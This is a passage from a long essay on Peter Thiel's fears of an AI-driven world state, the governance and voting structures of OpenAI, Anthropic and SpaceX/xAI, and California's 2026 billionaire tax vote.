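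History supports Thiel's second and fourth premises better than his theology does. Governments often keep powers they took in an emergency. The economist Robert Higgs called this a ratchet in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), because government grows in each crisis and shrinks only part of the way back.

The worst example is the decree that suspended civil liberties in Germany after the Reichstag fire of February 1933. It was supposedly a temporary defence against communist violence, but it stayed in force until the Nazi regime fell in 1945. Democracies have milder versions. In the 1970s a US Senate committee found that the country had been in a declared state of emergency continuously since 1933, and Congress passed a law that ends each emergency after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over the hostage crisis in Iran in November 1979, and every president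 since has renewed it, though the hostages came home in January 1981.

An emergency over AI might be even harder to end than a wartime one, because the danger that somebody will build a destructive AI would remain for as long as people knew how. The authority could always say that the absence of a disaster proved it was working, and nobody could safely test that claim by suspending the authority.

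Some emergency powers do end, though. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 and kept them after the Second World War. In December 1950 a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his to a policeman. He lost his case, but the judges criticised the continued use of a wartime law, and the government scrapped the cards in 1952. A citizen, judges and voters brought this about without pressure from a foreign rival. So a world authority with independent courts and real elections might still be corrected, even with "no outside left". But those checks might not survive, since a government that wanted to dismantle them would have no free countries to embarrass it or shelter its opponents.

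### What fear of the bomb produced

What happened after 1945 is the best test of the second premise. Thiel's interview included a clip from a 1946 film about the atom bomb, with the message that humanity must choose "one world or none". That year the United States proposed an international agency that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, and no country could veto its own punishment. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949.

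Nuclear weapons frightened people, and influential figures proposed a world authority, but after eighty years none exists. Governments instead created the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material into weapons. It has no police and cannot stop a determined state. North Korea left the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The history of nuclear weapons counts heavily against Thiel's account of how a world state would arise, because great powers fear each other at least as much as they fear the weapons.

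AI could be harder to control than atomic bombs, which require rare materials and large plants that inspectors can find. Training a frontier model also takes a very large data centre, so a treaty could begin by counting chips and leave individual programmers alone. But anyone can copy open-weight models, and the best of these trail the best public models by only a few months. If a dangerous capability ever ran on cheap hardware, inspecting large data centres would no longer be enough, and governments that wanted to stop it would have to watch far more people. The amount of surveillance an effective treaty would require therefore depends on how quickly dangerous capabilities can run on cheap hardware, and Thiel is right that advocates of strict control should have an answer to this problem.

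### Regulation short of a world government

Most of the people Thiel attacks are asking for much less than a world government. Tuddenham (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, describes two of the Nashville lectures from recordings that Politico obtained. Thiel accused Barack Obama of using AI because Democrats had no other ideas, and Pope Leo XIV of using it to distract people from child abuse in the Church. Obama had urged his party to develop a clear plan for AI. The pope, who published a book-length teaching on AI in May 2026, had urged companies to build ethical guardrails into their models. Thiel may be right about their motives, but those motives would not make a domestic policy or a moral appeal a step toward a world state.

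Tuddenham also points out that Thiel's position now differs from that of the heads of the largest AI companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the growth of its models' abilities so that safety work could catch up. Altman and Musk publicly supported him. Thiel told his Nashville audience that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded much research on AI risk, had "brainwashed" a significant portion of the people working on AI.

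There are two answers to the charge that Thiel sees world government everywhere. He gave one when Robinson put to him the view of Adrian Vermeule, a Harvard law professor, that big government can be good if it leaves each problem to the smallest unit able to solve it. Thiel answered that this fails for dangers people treat as absolute. The city of Palo Alto, for example, will not be deciding what to do about nuclear weapons. The other answer, which he did not give, is that a national rule on AI may drive the work abroad, so that its supporters soon want an international one. This is Vinge's point about competition, and it is the most plausible route from ordinary regulation to a world authority.

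In his other reply, to Douthat, Thiel said that some national regulators already govern the world in practice. Other countries follow the US Food and Drug Administration on medicines and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on reactors, so a cautious official in Washington can hold back a technology everywhere. This is partly true, but countries that follow a foreign regulator can stop when they want to. Russia and China approved their own Covid vaccines in 2020 without waiting for the Americans, and China connected a small modular reactor to its grid in 2021. Thiel fears a true world authority because it would not allow such exceptions.

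His idea of a forerunner of the Antichrist has also become very broad. In *The Pope and the Antichrist*, a 2026 essay for the magazine First Things, Thiel and Sam Wolfe argue that Pope Benedict XVI suspected the theologian Hans Küng of being one. Küng wanted the world's religions to agree on a shared ethic, because he thought there could be no peace among nations without peace among religions. He had no army, police force or budget to impose it. If the description can fit a professor who recommends dialogue, it is of little use in identifying which AI laws are dangerous.

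Thiel's argument applies much better to Yudkowsky's proposal. A worldwide ban backed by force would need an authority that could overrule any country, or an alliance of great powers acting as one, so the argument deserves a careful answer. Requiring companies to test a model before selling it, or to report a serious accident, raises few of the same worries.

### Power in private hands

Thiel opposes a world state on the general principle that nobody should trust unchecked power. If one company's AI were so far ahead of everyone else's that customers, rivals and courts could not restrain the company, Acton's warning would apply to its owners as well as to a government. Thiel said in 2018 that AI tends to centralise power, whereas he thought cryptocurrency would spread it out.

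Thiel comes closest to answering in another Hoover Institution interview. He agreed that there was something dangerous about elevating individuals, but suggested that a society that no longer allowed heterodox thought might be even more dangerous. The comparison is reasonable, but it leaves open how to prevent the first danger. A powerful company can also silence dissent, especially if it runs the systems people use to communicate.

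A libertarian could offer the better defence that companies cannot tax or imprison people, and that a customer who dislikes one AI can switch to another. This is a real difference between a firm and a state as long as several laboratories compete. The defence weakens as a company approaches the kind of monopoly Thiel recommends to founders, and weakens further when its customer is the government. People whose records the police search with Palantir's software did not choose Palantir and cannot cancel the contract.

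Thiel's critics point to Palantir, which Lichtenberg (2026) calls a surveillance company whose government contracts "depend on minimal oversight". Smiley (2026), in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, argues that Thiel has made himself a leading candidate for the role because he has the wealth, the influence and "the technology to help the state watch its citizens". But the Antichrist Thiel describes wins power by promising safety to a frightened world and then rules all of it. Thiel, who sells software to several governments and has close ties to Donald Trump and JD Vance, may be too powerful without meeting that description.

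The objection about surveillance is more serious than the joke about the Antichrist, because a state that wanted to watch everybody would have to combine records from many agencies, and Palantir has spent two decades making this easier. When Douthat asked whether the Antichrist might use the tools Thiel was building, Thiel said only that he obviously didn't think he was doing that. He has said elsewhere that Palantir's original task was to reduce terrorism while preserving civil liberties. The company says its customers own their data, and that its software can restrict who sees a record and log every search.

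This defence rests on a sensible idea. If precise tools stop an attack, a frightened public has less reason to demand crude and sweeping powers afterwards, so on Thiel's own premises Palantir might make a police state less likely. But an elected government controls the restrictions and the logs, and its successor can change them. A tool that makes limited surveillance cheaper also makes total surveillance cheaper, and Thiel would surely raise this objection himself if a UN agency were buying the software.

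Jacobin's *Peter Thiel, Would-Be Philosopher King, Takes on Democracy* (2025) links Palantir to Thiel's 2009 essay and concludes that he has a programme of "authoritarian control disguised as innovation". Thiel wrote that freedom and democracy were incompatible, and he has power at Palantir, but the programme connecting these facts is the critic's inference. The same facts fit a man who dislikes government and profits greatly from selling to it, which is inconsistent but much more ordinary than a plan for authoritarian control.

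### Who holds back the Antichrist?

Thiel often discusses the katechon, a Greek word from the New Testament for whatever holds back the Antichrist. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, used the word for political powers that keep the world from disorder. Farrow writes in *Corrupting the Katechon* that the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver introduced Thiel to Schmitt's ideas decades ago.

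Palaver has since argued publicly against Thiel's use of them. Palaver (2025), *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!*, rejects the claim that Christians need a political force to protect them from an anti-Christian world government. People who believe that a world tyranny is coming may decide that only a very strong state or company can hold it back. Fear of the Antichrist would then persuade people to give up their freedom, just as Thiel says fear of Armageddon does.

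Thiel is aware of at least part of this problem. He told Robinson that the United States was a natural candidate for both roles, because it had resisted a communist world state during the Cold War but could also become the centre of a world state if things went wrong there. He concluded that American presidential elections matter a great deal, a very different attitude from the one he had in 2009.

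Thiel has said less about what to do instead. Speaking to Robinson, he recommended thinking very hard, keeping some globalisation without trusting it, and sending people who do not believe in free trade to negotiate trade treaties. None of this would stop a laboratory from releasing a dangerous model. Motycka, in *Thiel's 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*, was similarly disappointed in Nashville, where Thiel lectured for some six hours over four Mondays without delivering what he had promised. Thiel accepts that AI might be catastrophic, so he needs some way to reduce the danger without a world authority. National testing rules, legal liability and limited treaties are the obvious candidates, but he tends to treat such rules as the first steps toward one.

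### Less hopeful than Kurzweil

Thiel has usually expected less from AI than Kurzweil does, though his funding of the Singularity Institute gave him a reputation as a believer in the Singularity. In *Zero to One* he wrote that computers would work alongside people for a long time and that worrying about machines replacing people was a task for the twenty-second century. He made that forecast in 2014, the year Founders Fund sold its DeepMind shares, and it now seems much less plausible.

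By 2025 Thiel took AI more seriously, but he told Douthat that it was roughly comparable to the internet of the late 1990s, which would make it very important but not the most important event in human history. In December 2025 he told three young journalists, in The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’*, that he had long disliked the subject. AI has since helped to solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics, which the internet of the 1990s did not do, so his comparison already looks too modest.

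Thiel supports AI mainly because he fears stagnation without it. He told Robinson that the new technologies were dangerous but that it was "even more dangerous not to do them". He argued that in a society without growth, one person can gain only at another's expense, and politics becomes nastier and more authoritarian. Kurzweil expects AI to bring abundance, whereas Thiel hopes it will at least end the stagnation. In an interview quoted by Arc, he called stagnation and existential risk "complementary, not contradictory", because fear of catastrophe leads people to stop the research that would produce growth.

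Thiel also disagrees with transhumanists about what they should want. According to Cannon, he complains that their ambitions fall short of the transformation Christianity promises. When Douthat asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure, Thiel hesitated so long before saying yes that he "launched a million outraged hot takes", according to WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist*. *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, by d’Ancona, quotes him telling Douthat about "another type of a bad singularity", by which he meant a totalitarian world state.

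## OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX: attempts to stop one person controlling AI

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and their colleagues founded OpenAI in 2015 largely because they feared that Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, would build AGI first and control it. Within two years some of them had the same fear about one another. OpenAI has since tried a non-profit board, a limit on investors' profits and a public benefit corporation. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, lets an independent trust choose most of its board. Musk, by contrast, holds more than four-fifths of the votes at SpaceX, the rocket company that has owned his AI laboratory, xAI, since February 2026.

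### Someone other than Google

Musk and Larry Page were friends until they fell out over what AI might do to humanity. The physicist Max Tegmark heard them argue at a party in Napa Valley and described the argument in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. Page thought digital life was the natural next step in cosmic evolution and would almost certainly turn out well if people let it be free. Musk asked how Page could be sure it would not destroy everything people care about. Page accused him of being "specieist", meaning he thought less of some minds because they ran on silicon.

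Later accounts date the argument between Musk and Page to 2013 or 2015, and most of them come from Musk or people close to him. Tegmark's institute had also taken money from Musk, though his book treats Page's view as a serious position. The argument was more than party talk because Page ran Google, and he and Brin controlled most of its shareholder votes.

Emails disclosed through Musk's later lawsuit show how this worry led to the founding of OpenAI. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that stopping people from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a non-profit through which the technology would belong to the world. In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and described its philosophy as "one mind to rule the world".

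Altman had concluded from Vinge's argument about competition that if somebody is going to build AGI anyway, it should be somebody trustworthy. But any number of founders can believe they are trustworthy. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought they could develop AI more safely, and Musk started xAI in 2023 as an alternative to both OpenAI and Google. OpenAI helped prevent a Google monopoly, but it also released ChatGPT, which pushed Google into the race that Brin now urges his staff to win.

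The first safeguard was OpenAI's non-profit structure. A non-profit has no shareholders, so nobody can buy a majority of it, and its directors normally choose their own successors. The founders also promised to share their work widely, but did not intend to share all of it for ever. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led the research, wrote to the others that everyone should benefit from AI after OpenAI had built it, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered, "Yup." The founders were promising the public access to AI's benefits, while a board the public did not elect would keep control.

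### The founders' dispute of 2017

By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had worked out that competing with DeepMind would take far more computing power than donors were likely to pay for, and discussed starting a for-profit company. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. In an email that partly confirms this, he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to a dozen or more members.

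On 20 September Sutskever replied to Musk on behalf of himself and another co-founder, Greg Brockman. He wrote that the proposed structure offered Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said that he did not want this control, but Sutskever thought the negotiations had shown how much it mattered to him. Sutskever argued that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which all of them feared Demis Hassabis might create, so it would be a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

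Sutskever was also uncomfortable with Altman. In the same email he asked why the title of chief executive was so important to Altman and how AGI connected to his political goals. Musk replied that he had had enough and would give no more money until the others committed to staying with the non-profit.

Both sides in the lawsuit had reasons to publicise the emails that suited them, but Sutskever wrote his years before the trial. His argument applies even if Musk was sincere, because a promise to give up control later depends on the goodwill of whoever has control. The founders therefore had to judge the structure by what it would let Musk do, regardless of what he intended in 2017.

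Musk left OpenAI in 2018 after failing to persuade its other leaders to accept his plans, according to Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. He had wanted to attach the laboratory to Tesla, his car company. That December he told his former colleagues that even several hundred million dollars would not make them relevant beside Google, and that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

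### A cap on profits

He was right about the money. In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company governed by the non-profit's board. Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI said it expected lower caps for later investors. Only a minority of directors could have a financial stake in the company, and those directors could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

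The cap limited who would benefit if OpenAI became extremely valuable, but it didn't affect who made decisions. A limit of 100 times also left investors and employees with a very strong interest in growth. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but OpenAI trained its models in Microsoft's data centres.

### Five days in November 2023

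In June 2023 Altman told an interviewer that nobody should trust one person with this technology, and that "the board can fire me, I think that's important". Five months later, on 17 November, four of OpenAI's six directors, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as board chair, and he resigned from the company that day.

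The directors had the legal right to do this. But the staff could leave, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to go unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Late on 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive and that three of the four directors who had voted against him would leave the board.

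Money helped make the threat credible. OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company fell apart. Even an employee who thought the board might be right had good reason to sign, because the shares would be worth very little if most of the staff left. Once several hundred people had signed, staying seemed riskier than leaving.

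Standing firm would not have helped the directors, because if the staff had gone to Microsoft, they would have carried on much the same research in a company where the non-profit had no vote. Helen Toner, one of the directors, reportedly said that letting OpenAI collapse could be consistent with its mission. That would be true if OpenAI's work ended with it, but it is hard to see how moving the work to Microsoft would have served the mission. Sutskever later testified that the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, which would have left one fewer independent laboratory.

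The directors caused some of the failure themselves. They told the staff almost nothing about their reasons, although Sutskever, according to his testimony in Musk's case, had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". They also had no successor whom the staff would follow. A law firm reviewing the affair concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It blamed a breakdown in trust and found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. A board that published its case against a dangerous model might get more support from its employees, many of whom joined because they cared about safety, but it would face the same threats from anyone who stood to lose money.

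### OpenAI as a public benefit corporation

In December 2024 OpenAI announced plans for a new structure in which the non-profit would no longer control the business. Former employees, charities and Musk objected. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and the attorneys general of both states, who supervise charities there, were already looking into the plan. After talks with them, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control. It completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

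The business is now a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group and no longer has profit caps. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft had roughly 27%, and employees and other investors had the remaining 47%. Any shares issued since will have reduced those percentages. The Foundation can claim more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years.

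The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through its right to appoint every director and remove any of them at any time, a right that does not depend on its 26% stake. A Foundation committee can order the company to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety standards. Under the terms agreed with Delaware, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security.

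These powers are strong on paper, but when the new structure began, nearly all the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so mostly the same people supervised the company and ran it. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors would not sit on the company's board. The pressures of 2023 have also grown with the company, which was worth $852 billion by May 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). A committee that blocked an important model would now disappoint far more shareholders, including many engineers whose cooperation it would need.

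### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. He argued that he had given $38 million to a charity and that Altman and Brockman had turned it into a business without his knowledge. He asked for $150 billion in damages, to go to a charitable trust, and for a court order unwinding the for-profit structure (Fortune, 2026). He also wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their posts (Ruwitch, 2026).

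The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its promises.

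OpenAI won because Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether its founders had betrayed the charity. Musk was also an awkward person to raise the question, because he owned a competing laboratory that would have gained from OpenAI's breakup, and the 2017 emails show that he too had wanted a for-profit company, under his own control. The two attorneys general achieved more by negotiating with OpenAI than Musk did by suing it.

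### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, and its directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), used Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain how this differs from an ordinary corporation. Twitter's directors would have had to accept an offer so far above their advisers' valuation even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run the company, he explained, while directors of a public benefit corporation could have refused it.

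This protects directors who want to put the mission first, but it does little to make reluctant directors do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance, and "the benefit of humanity" is much harder to measure than profit. Anthropic therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its five trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, and they choose four of its seven directors.

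Anthropic's founders have a separate source of power, a single "Class F" share created for a company that the seven co-founders own. Anthropic created it before selling shares to the public in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale, the share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. The buyers of ordinary shares divide the remaining 49.9%, so the founders can outvote them even if every buyer agrees. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, their share follows the public vote.

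Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. The seven together therefore own roughly a tenth of the company.

#### How the company chooses trustees

Anthropic's board picked the first trustees in 2023, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explained at the time. Trustees now choose one another by majority vote, after notifying a board committee. They serve one-year terms. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), they can renew these terms without limit. Neither shareholders nor the public can vote a trustee out.

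The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation. The other trustees are the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat was empty when the company listed its shares. Its previous holder, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left the trust in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that he did anything improper, but a trustee who might later want a job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, even if he owns none of its shares.

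Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' careers support his view, since none of the four became known for work in AI safety. This may matter less for appointing directors than for judging whether a particular model is dangerous. The trustees would have to make that judgment before they could sensibly replace a board for releasing the model.

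#### How far the trustees' power goes

Under Anthropic's registration statement, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. These descriptions can both be right if the trustees stop decisions through the directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis of the charter in force before the listing, found that Anthropic had to notify the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. The trustees could then ask their directors to vote against the step, or replace directors who would not.

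For much of 2026, however, the trustees' directors were not a majority of the sitting board. One of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in late October. That left three directors the trust had chosen and three shareholders had chosen, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. According to loops, the chief executive could break a tie, so Dario Amodei's side would have won on an ordinary question. The trustees could have restored their majority at any time by filling the seat.

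One of the trust's four choices is less secure than the rest, even with every seat full. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese account of a TechCrunch report, a committee of the board can refuse to approve the trust's choice for one "designated" seat, or its removal of that director without cause. If the committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, refuses, Anthropic's employees vote on the matter.

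Anthropic's trustees can count on three directors and its founders on three, while the seventh may depend on the staff. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees decided who ran the company by threatening to leave. Anthropic has in effect given its employees a vote in a similar dispute, which is more orderly than a walkout. But the employees also own shares, so a vote on whether to slow down for safety would affect their own wealth.

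There may be other ways to overrule the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique from before the share sale, said that a large enough group of shareholders could apparently change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. In October, loops found no such override in the charter, but the trust agreement, which might contain one, was still secret. Without knowing who can remove the trust, outsiders can hardly judge how strong a check it is.

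Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, because they and the employees together can overrule the trust. That seems a fair description of how the company runs day to day, although the trustees would have much more power if the staff sided with them. The balance will shift when the founders leave, because their special share disappears once their joint company has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so a hostile buyer could not replace all the shareholders' directors at once.

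#### Paying for the computers

Anthropic's biggest outside shareholders, Amazon and Google, owned 14.6% and 13.4% of the company after the listing, all in shares without ordinary voting rights. This keeps Google, the parent company of a rival laboratory, from voting in Anthropic's elections.

Anthropic still depends on them, because it buys computing power from both. Zinner puts its spending commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Its contracts with suppliers govern when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier has used its rights under these contracts to put pressure on the company. But the contracts affect what a cautious board could do, because Anthropic would still have to pay for the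 data centres if its directors delayed a profitable model for a year.

Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the share sale, enough to cover the first-year commitments one and a half times without any revenue. OpenAI's directors had nothing close to that much money in 2023. A safety delay of some months therefore now looks affordable at Anthropic, if the staff would accept it. A delay of several years looks much harder to afford, because the commitments continue even if the models don't earn enough to pay for them.

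### Musk's votes at SpaceX

Musk's power at SpaceX is close to the "unilateral absolute control" that Sutskever objected to. SpaceX took over xAI on 2 February 2026 and in May filed to sell shares to the public. Much like Alphabet, it has Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten. investingLive (2026) reports that Musk held 12.3% of the Class A shares and 93.6% of the Class B shares, which gave him 85.1% of the votes. By June the company expected him to keep more than 82% of the votes after the sale, according to JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026).

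Under SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class B shareholders alone elect most of the board, which is more unusual than the size of Musk's majority. He therefore controls the board as long as he has a majority of the Class B votes, even if he loses his majority of the total. If SpaceX's Class B shares convert to ordinary shares when sold, as Alphabet's do, Musk could sell about 93% of his and still outvote the other Class B holders, whereas Page and Brin could sell only about 9% of theirs.

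Only SpaceX's Class B shareholders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. In a letter of protest reported by Fortune, officials of several pension funds wrote that, "as a mathematical matter", nobody could dismiss him unless he voted against himself. SpaceX's directors still owe the other shareholders duties that courts can enforce. But directors who wanted to slow down xAI could not dismiss Musk the way OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023.

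xAI did once have a public purpose written into its legal form. Musk registered it in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, and by May 2024 it had dropped that status, CNBC reported the following year. He told OpenAI's staff in 2017 that his control would fade as the company grew. At SpaceX he has arranged for it to last.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who elects most of the board | The OpenAI Foundation | The trust, with one seat open to an employee vote | Musk |
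| Who elects the rest | The OpenAI Foundation | The seven founders | Musk |
| Who chooses those electors | The Foundation's own directors | The trustees choose one another; the founders are fixed | Nobody |
| Can the board remove the chief executive against his will? | Yes, but the attempt in 2023 failed | Yes, though nobody has tried | No |

Control of one company does not give Musk control of AI. In November 2026 he said that xAI's next model was not as good as Anthropic's best. SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Three months at that rate would equal four-fifths of SpaceX's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. If Musk cut Anthropic off, he would hurt a rival but lose one of his largest customers. Neither Anthropic's trustees nor SpaceX's other shareholders have a say in that decision.

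### What the men in charge propose

Dario Amodei said in February 2026 that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in AI, which had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident". *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reports that he thought chance had partly determined who led the AI companies. In a January 2026 essay, he had warned of personal fortunes in the trillions and the political influence they would buy. He and his co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth.

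The promise is generous and would reduce the founders' ability to pay for political campaigns, but it would not reduce their power over Anthropic. If they gave away 80% of their shares, they would own about 2% of the company and still cast 50.1% of the general votes, because the Class F share's votes don't depend on how many other shares they own. "By accident" is also only half right. Chance may explain why Anthropic grew so fast, but eight months after that interview its lawyers filed the papers that gave the founders a majority of the general votes that issuing new shares cannot dilute.

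Amodei's other remedy is government regulation. In June 2026 he argued that governments should be able to block dangerous AI systems. Such a law would limit him, Musk and Altman, regardless of who held the votes in their companies. Critics often say that large companies welcome regulation because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply with it. This law could well have that effect, but it would still limit Anthropic.

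In an August interview reported in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026), Altman raised a different worry, that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI. He thought the fear of losing control of the technology could bring this about, because frightened people would agree to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". Thiel's argument about the Antichrist is similar. Wheatley took Altman's remarks as a dig at Amodei, though a month later Altman publicly backed Amodei's call for the industry to slow down.

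Altman's alternative was for people to "deeply control the future", with society and the models evolving together. His example was a coming boom in small businesses started with the help of AI. Those businesses would be able to use OpenAI's models but not control them. OpenAI has released two open-weight models but keeps its most powerful ones closed. Wheatley reports no proposal from Altman that would let an outsider overrule OpenAI's board.

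Altman was not due to receive any shares in the 2025 restructuring. His position rests on the loyalty of staff and investors, so a rule about voting shares would hardly affect him. His case therefore illustrates better than Musk's why counting votes is not enough.

Musk has been more open about wanting control, at least over robots. In October 2025 he told Tesla's investors that he would not feel comfortable building a "robot army" if they could later remove him, and that he wanted strong influence over it, though not outright control. He feared that others might misuse what he had built. Sutskever had the same fear in 2017 and concluded that nobody should have that much power, including the person worried about its misuse.

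Of all these proposals, Amodei's proposed blocking power comes closest to giving someone authority over the founders. But it applies most naturally to the release of a model, and the leading laboratories already keep stronger models for their own use. If recursive self-improvement works as Brin hopes, the most important model may be one that a company never releases.

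## The 2026 vote on taxing California's billionaires and the AI industry's election money

A founder whom shareholders can't outvote still has to obey the law, but he can spend heavily to influence it. In November 2026 Californians voted on a one-time tax on billionaires. Sergey Brin and other technology billionaires funded a campaign that outspent the tax's supporters by more than ten to one, and the tax lost by 52.8% to 47.2%. Voters also narrowly approved a rival measure, funded by much the same donors, that bans such taxes in future. Several of the people with the most to lose from the tax own large parts of the companies that build AI, though neither measure was about AI.

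### What Proposition 40 would have taxed

Proposition 40 would have taxed 5% of the net worth of anyone who lived in California on 1 January 2026 and was worth more than $1 billion. The union Service Employees International Union-United Healthcare Workers West sponsored it. Under the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*, the rate rose gradually between $1 billion and $1.1 billion, so someone worth $1.05 billion would have paid 2.5%. The tax covered shares, private businesses, intellectual property and art, but not real estate, most pensions, or goods that stayed outside California for at least 270 days of the year.

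The money would have gone mainly to make up for federal cuts, with 90% for healthcare and the rest for education and food assistance. The California Budget & Policy Center, a research group, gives the example of Meta founder Mark Zuckerberg, who would have owed about $10 billion on a fortune of about $200 billion. He could have paid it over five years, with a yearly charge on the unpaid balance.

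Supporters argued that the income tax misses most of what founders gain, because California taxes gains on shares only when the owner sells them. The California Budget & Policy Center cites research, partly by one of the measure's authors, showing that Brin and Larry Page sold no Alphabet stock and took no pay or dividends from the company in 2019, 2020 and 2023. They probably owed no income tax on their Alphabet holdings in those years.

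ITEP, a tax research institute that published the drafters' case, estimates that US billionaires paid 24% of their "true economic income" in taxes in 2018–20, while the average American paid 30%. The comparison counts gains on unsold shares as income, which opponents of a wealth tax dispute.

### Taxing shares that carry control

Founders objected in particular to a clause about voting power. For some business stakes, it required the state to presume that an owner's percentage of the company was at least as large as his percentage of the votes. Fox (2026) pointed out in *Proposed Billionaire Tax Exposes Dual-Share Racket* that the real rate for Brin and a few others might therefore be far above 5%.

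A founder might own 6% of a company and have 25% of the votes, which is roughly Brin's position at Alphabet. If the state taxed him as though he owned 25%, his bill would be 1.25% of the company's value, or about 21% of the value of his own shares.

The clause may not have applied to Alphabet. It did not cover publicly traded assets, and the drafters said that super-voting shares counted as publicly traded. Walczak, in *Yes, the California Wealth Tax Could Tax Voting Interests*, was not convinced, because nobody can buy a founder's super-voting shares on an exchange. He accepted that the drafters had not meant to tax votes and that the tax authorities might well agree with them. But voters, unlike a legislature, could not correct the wording. A founder could have submitted his own appraisal, but risked a penalty of up to 40% of any tax he understated.

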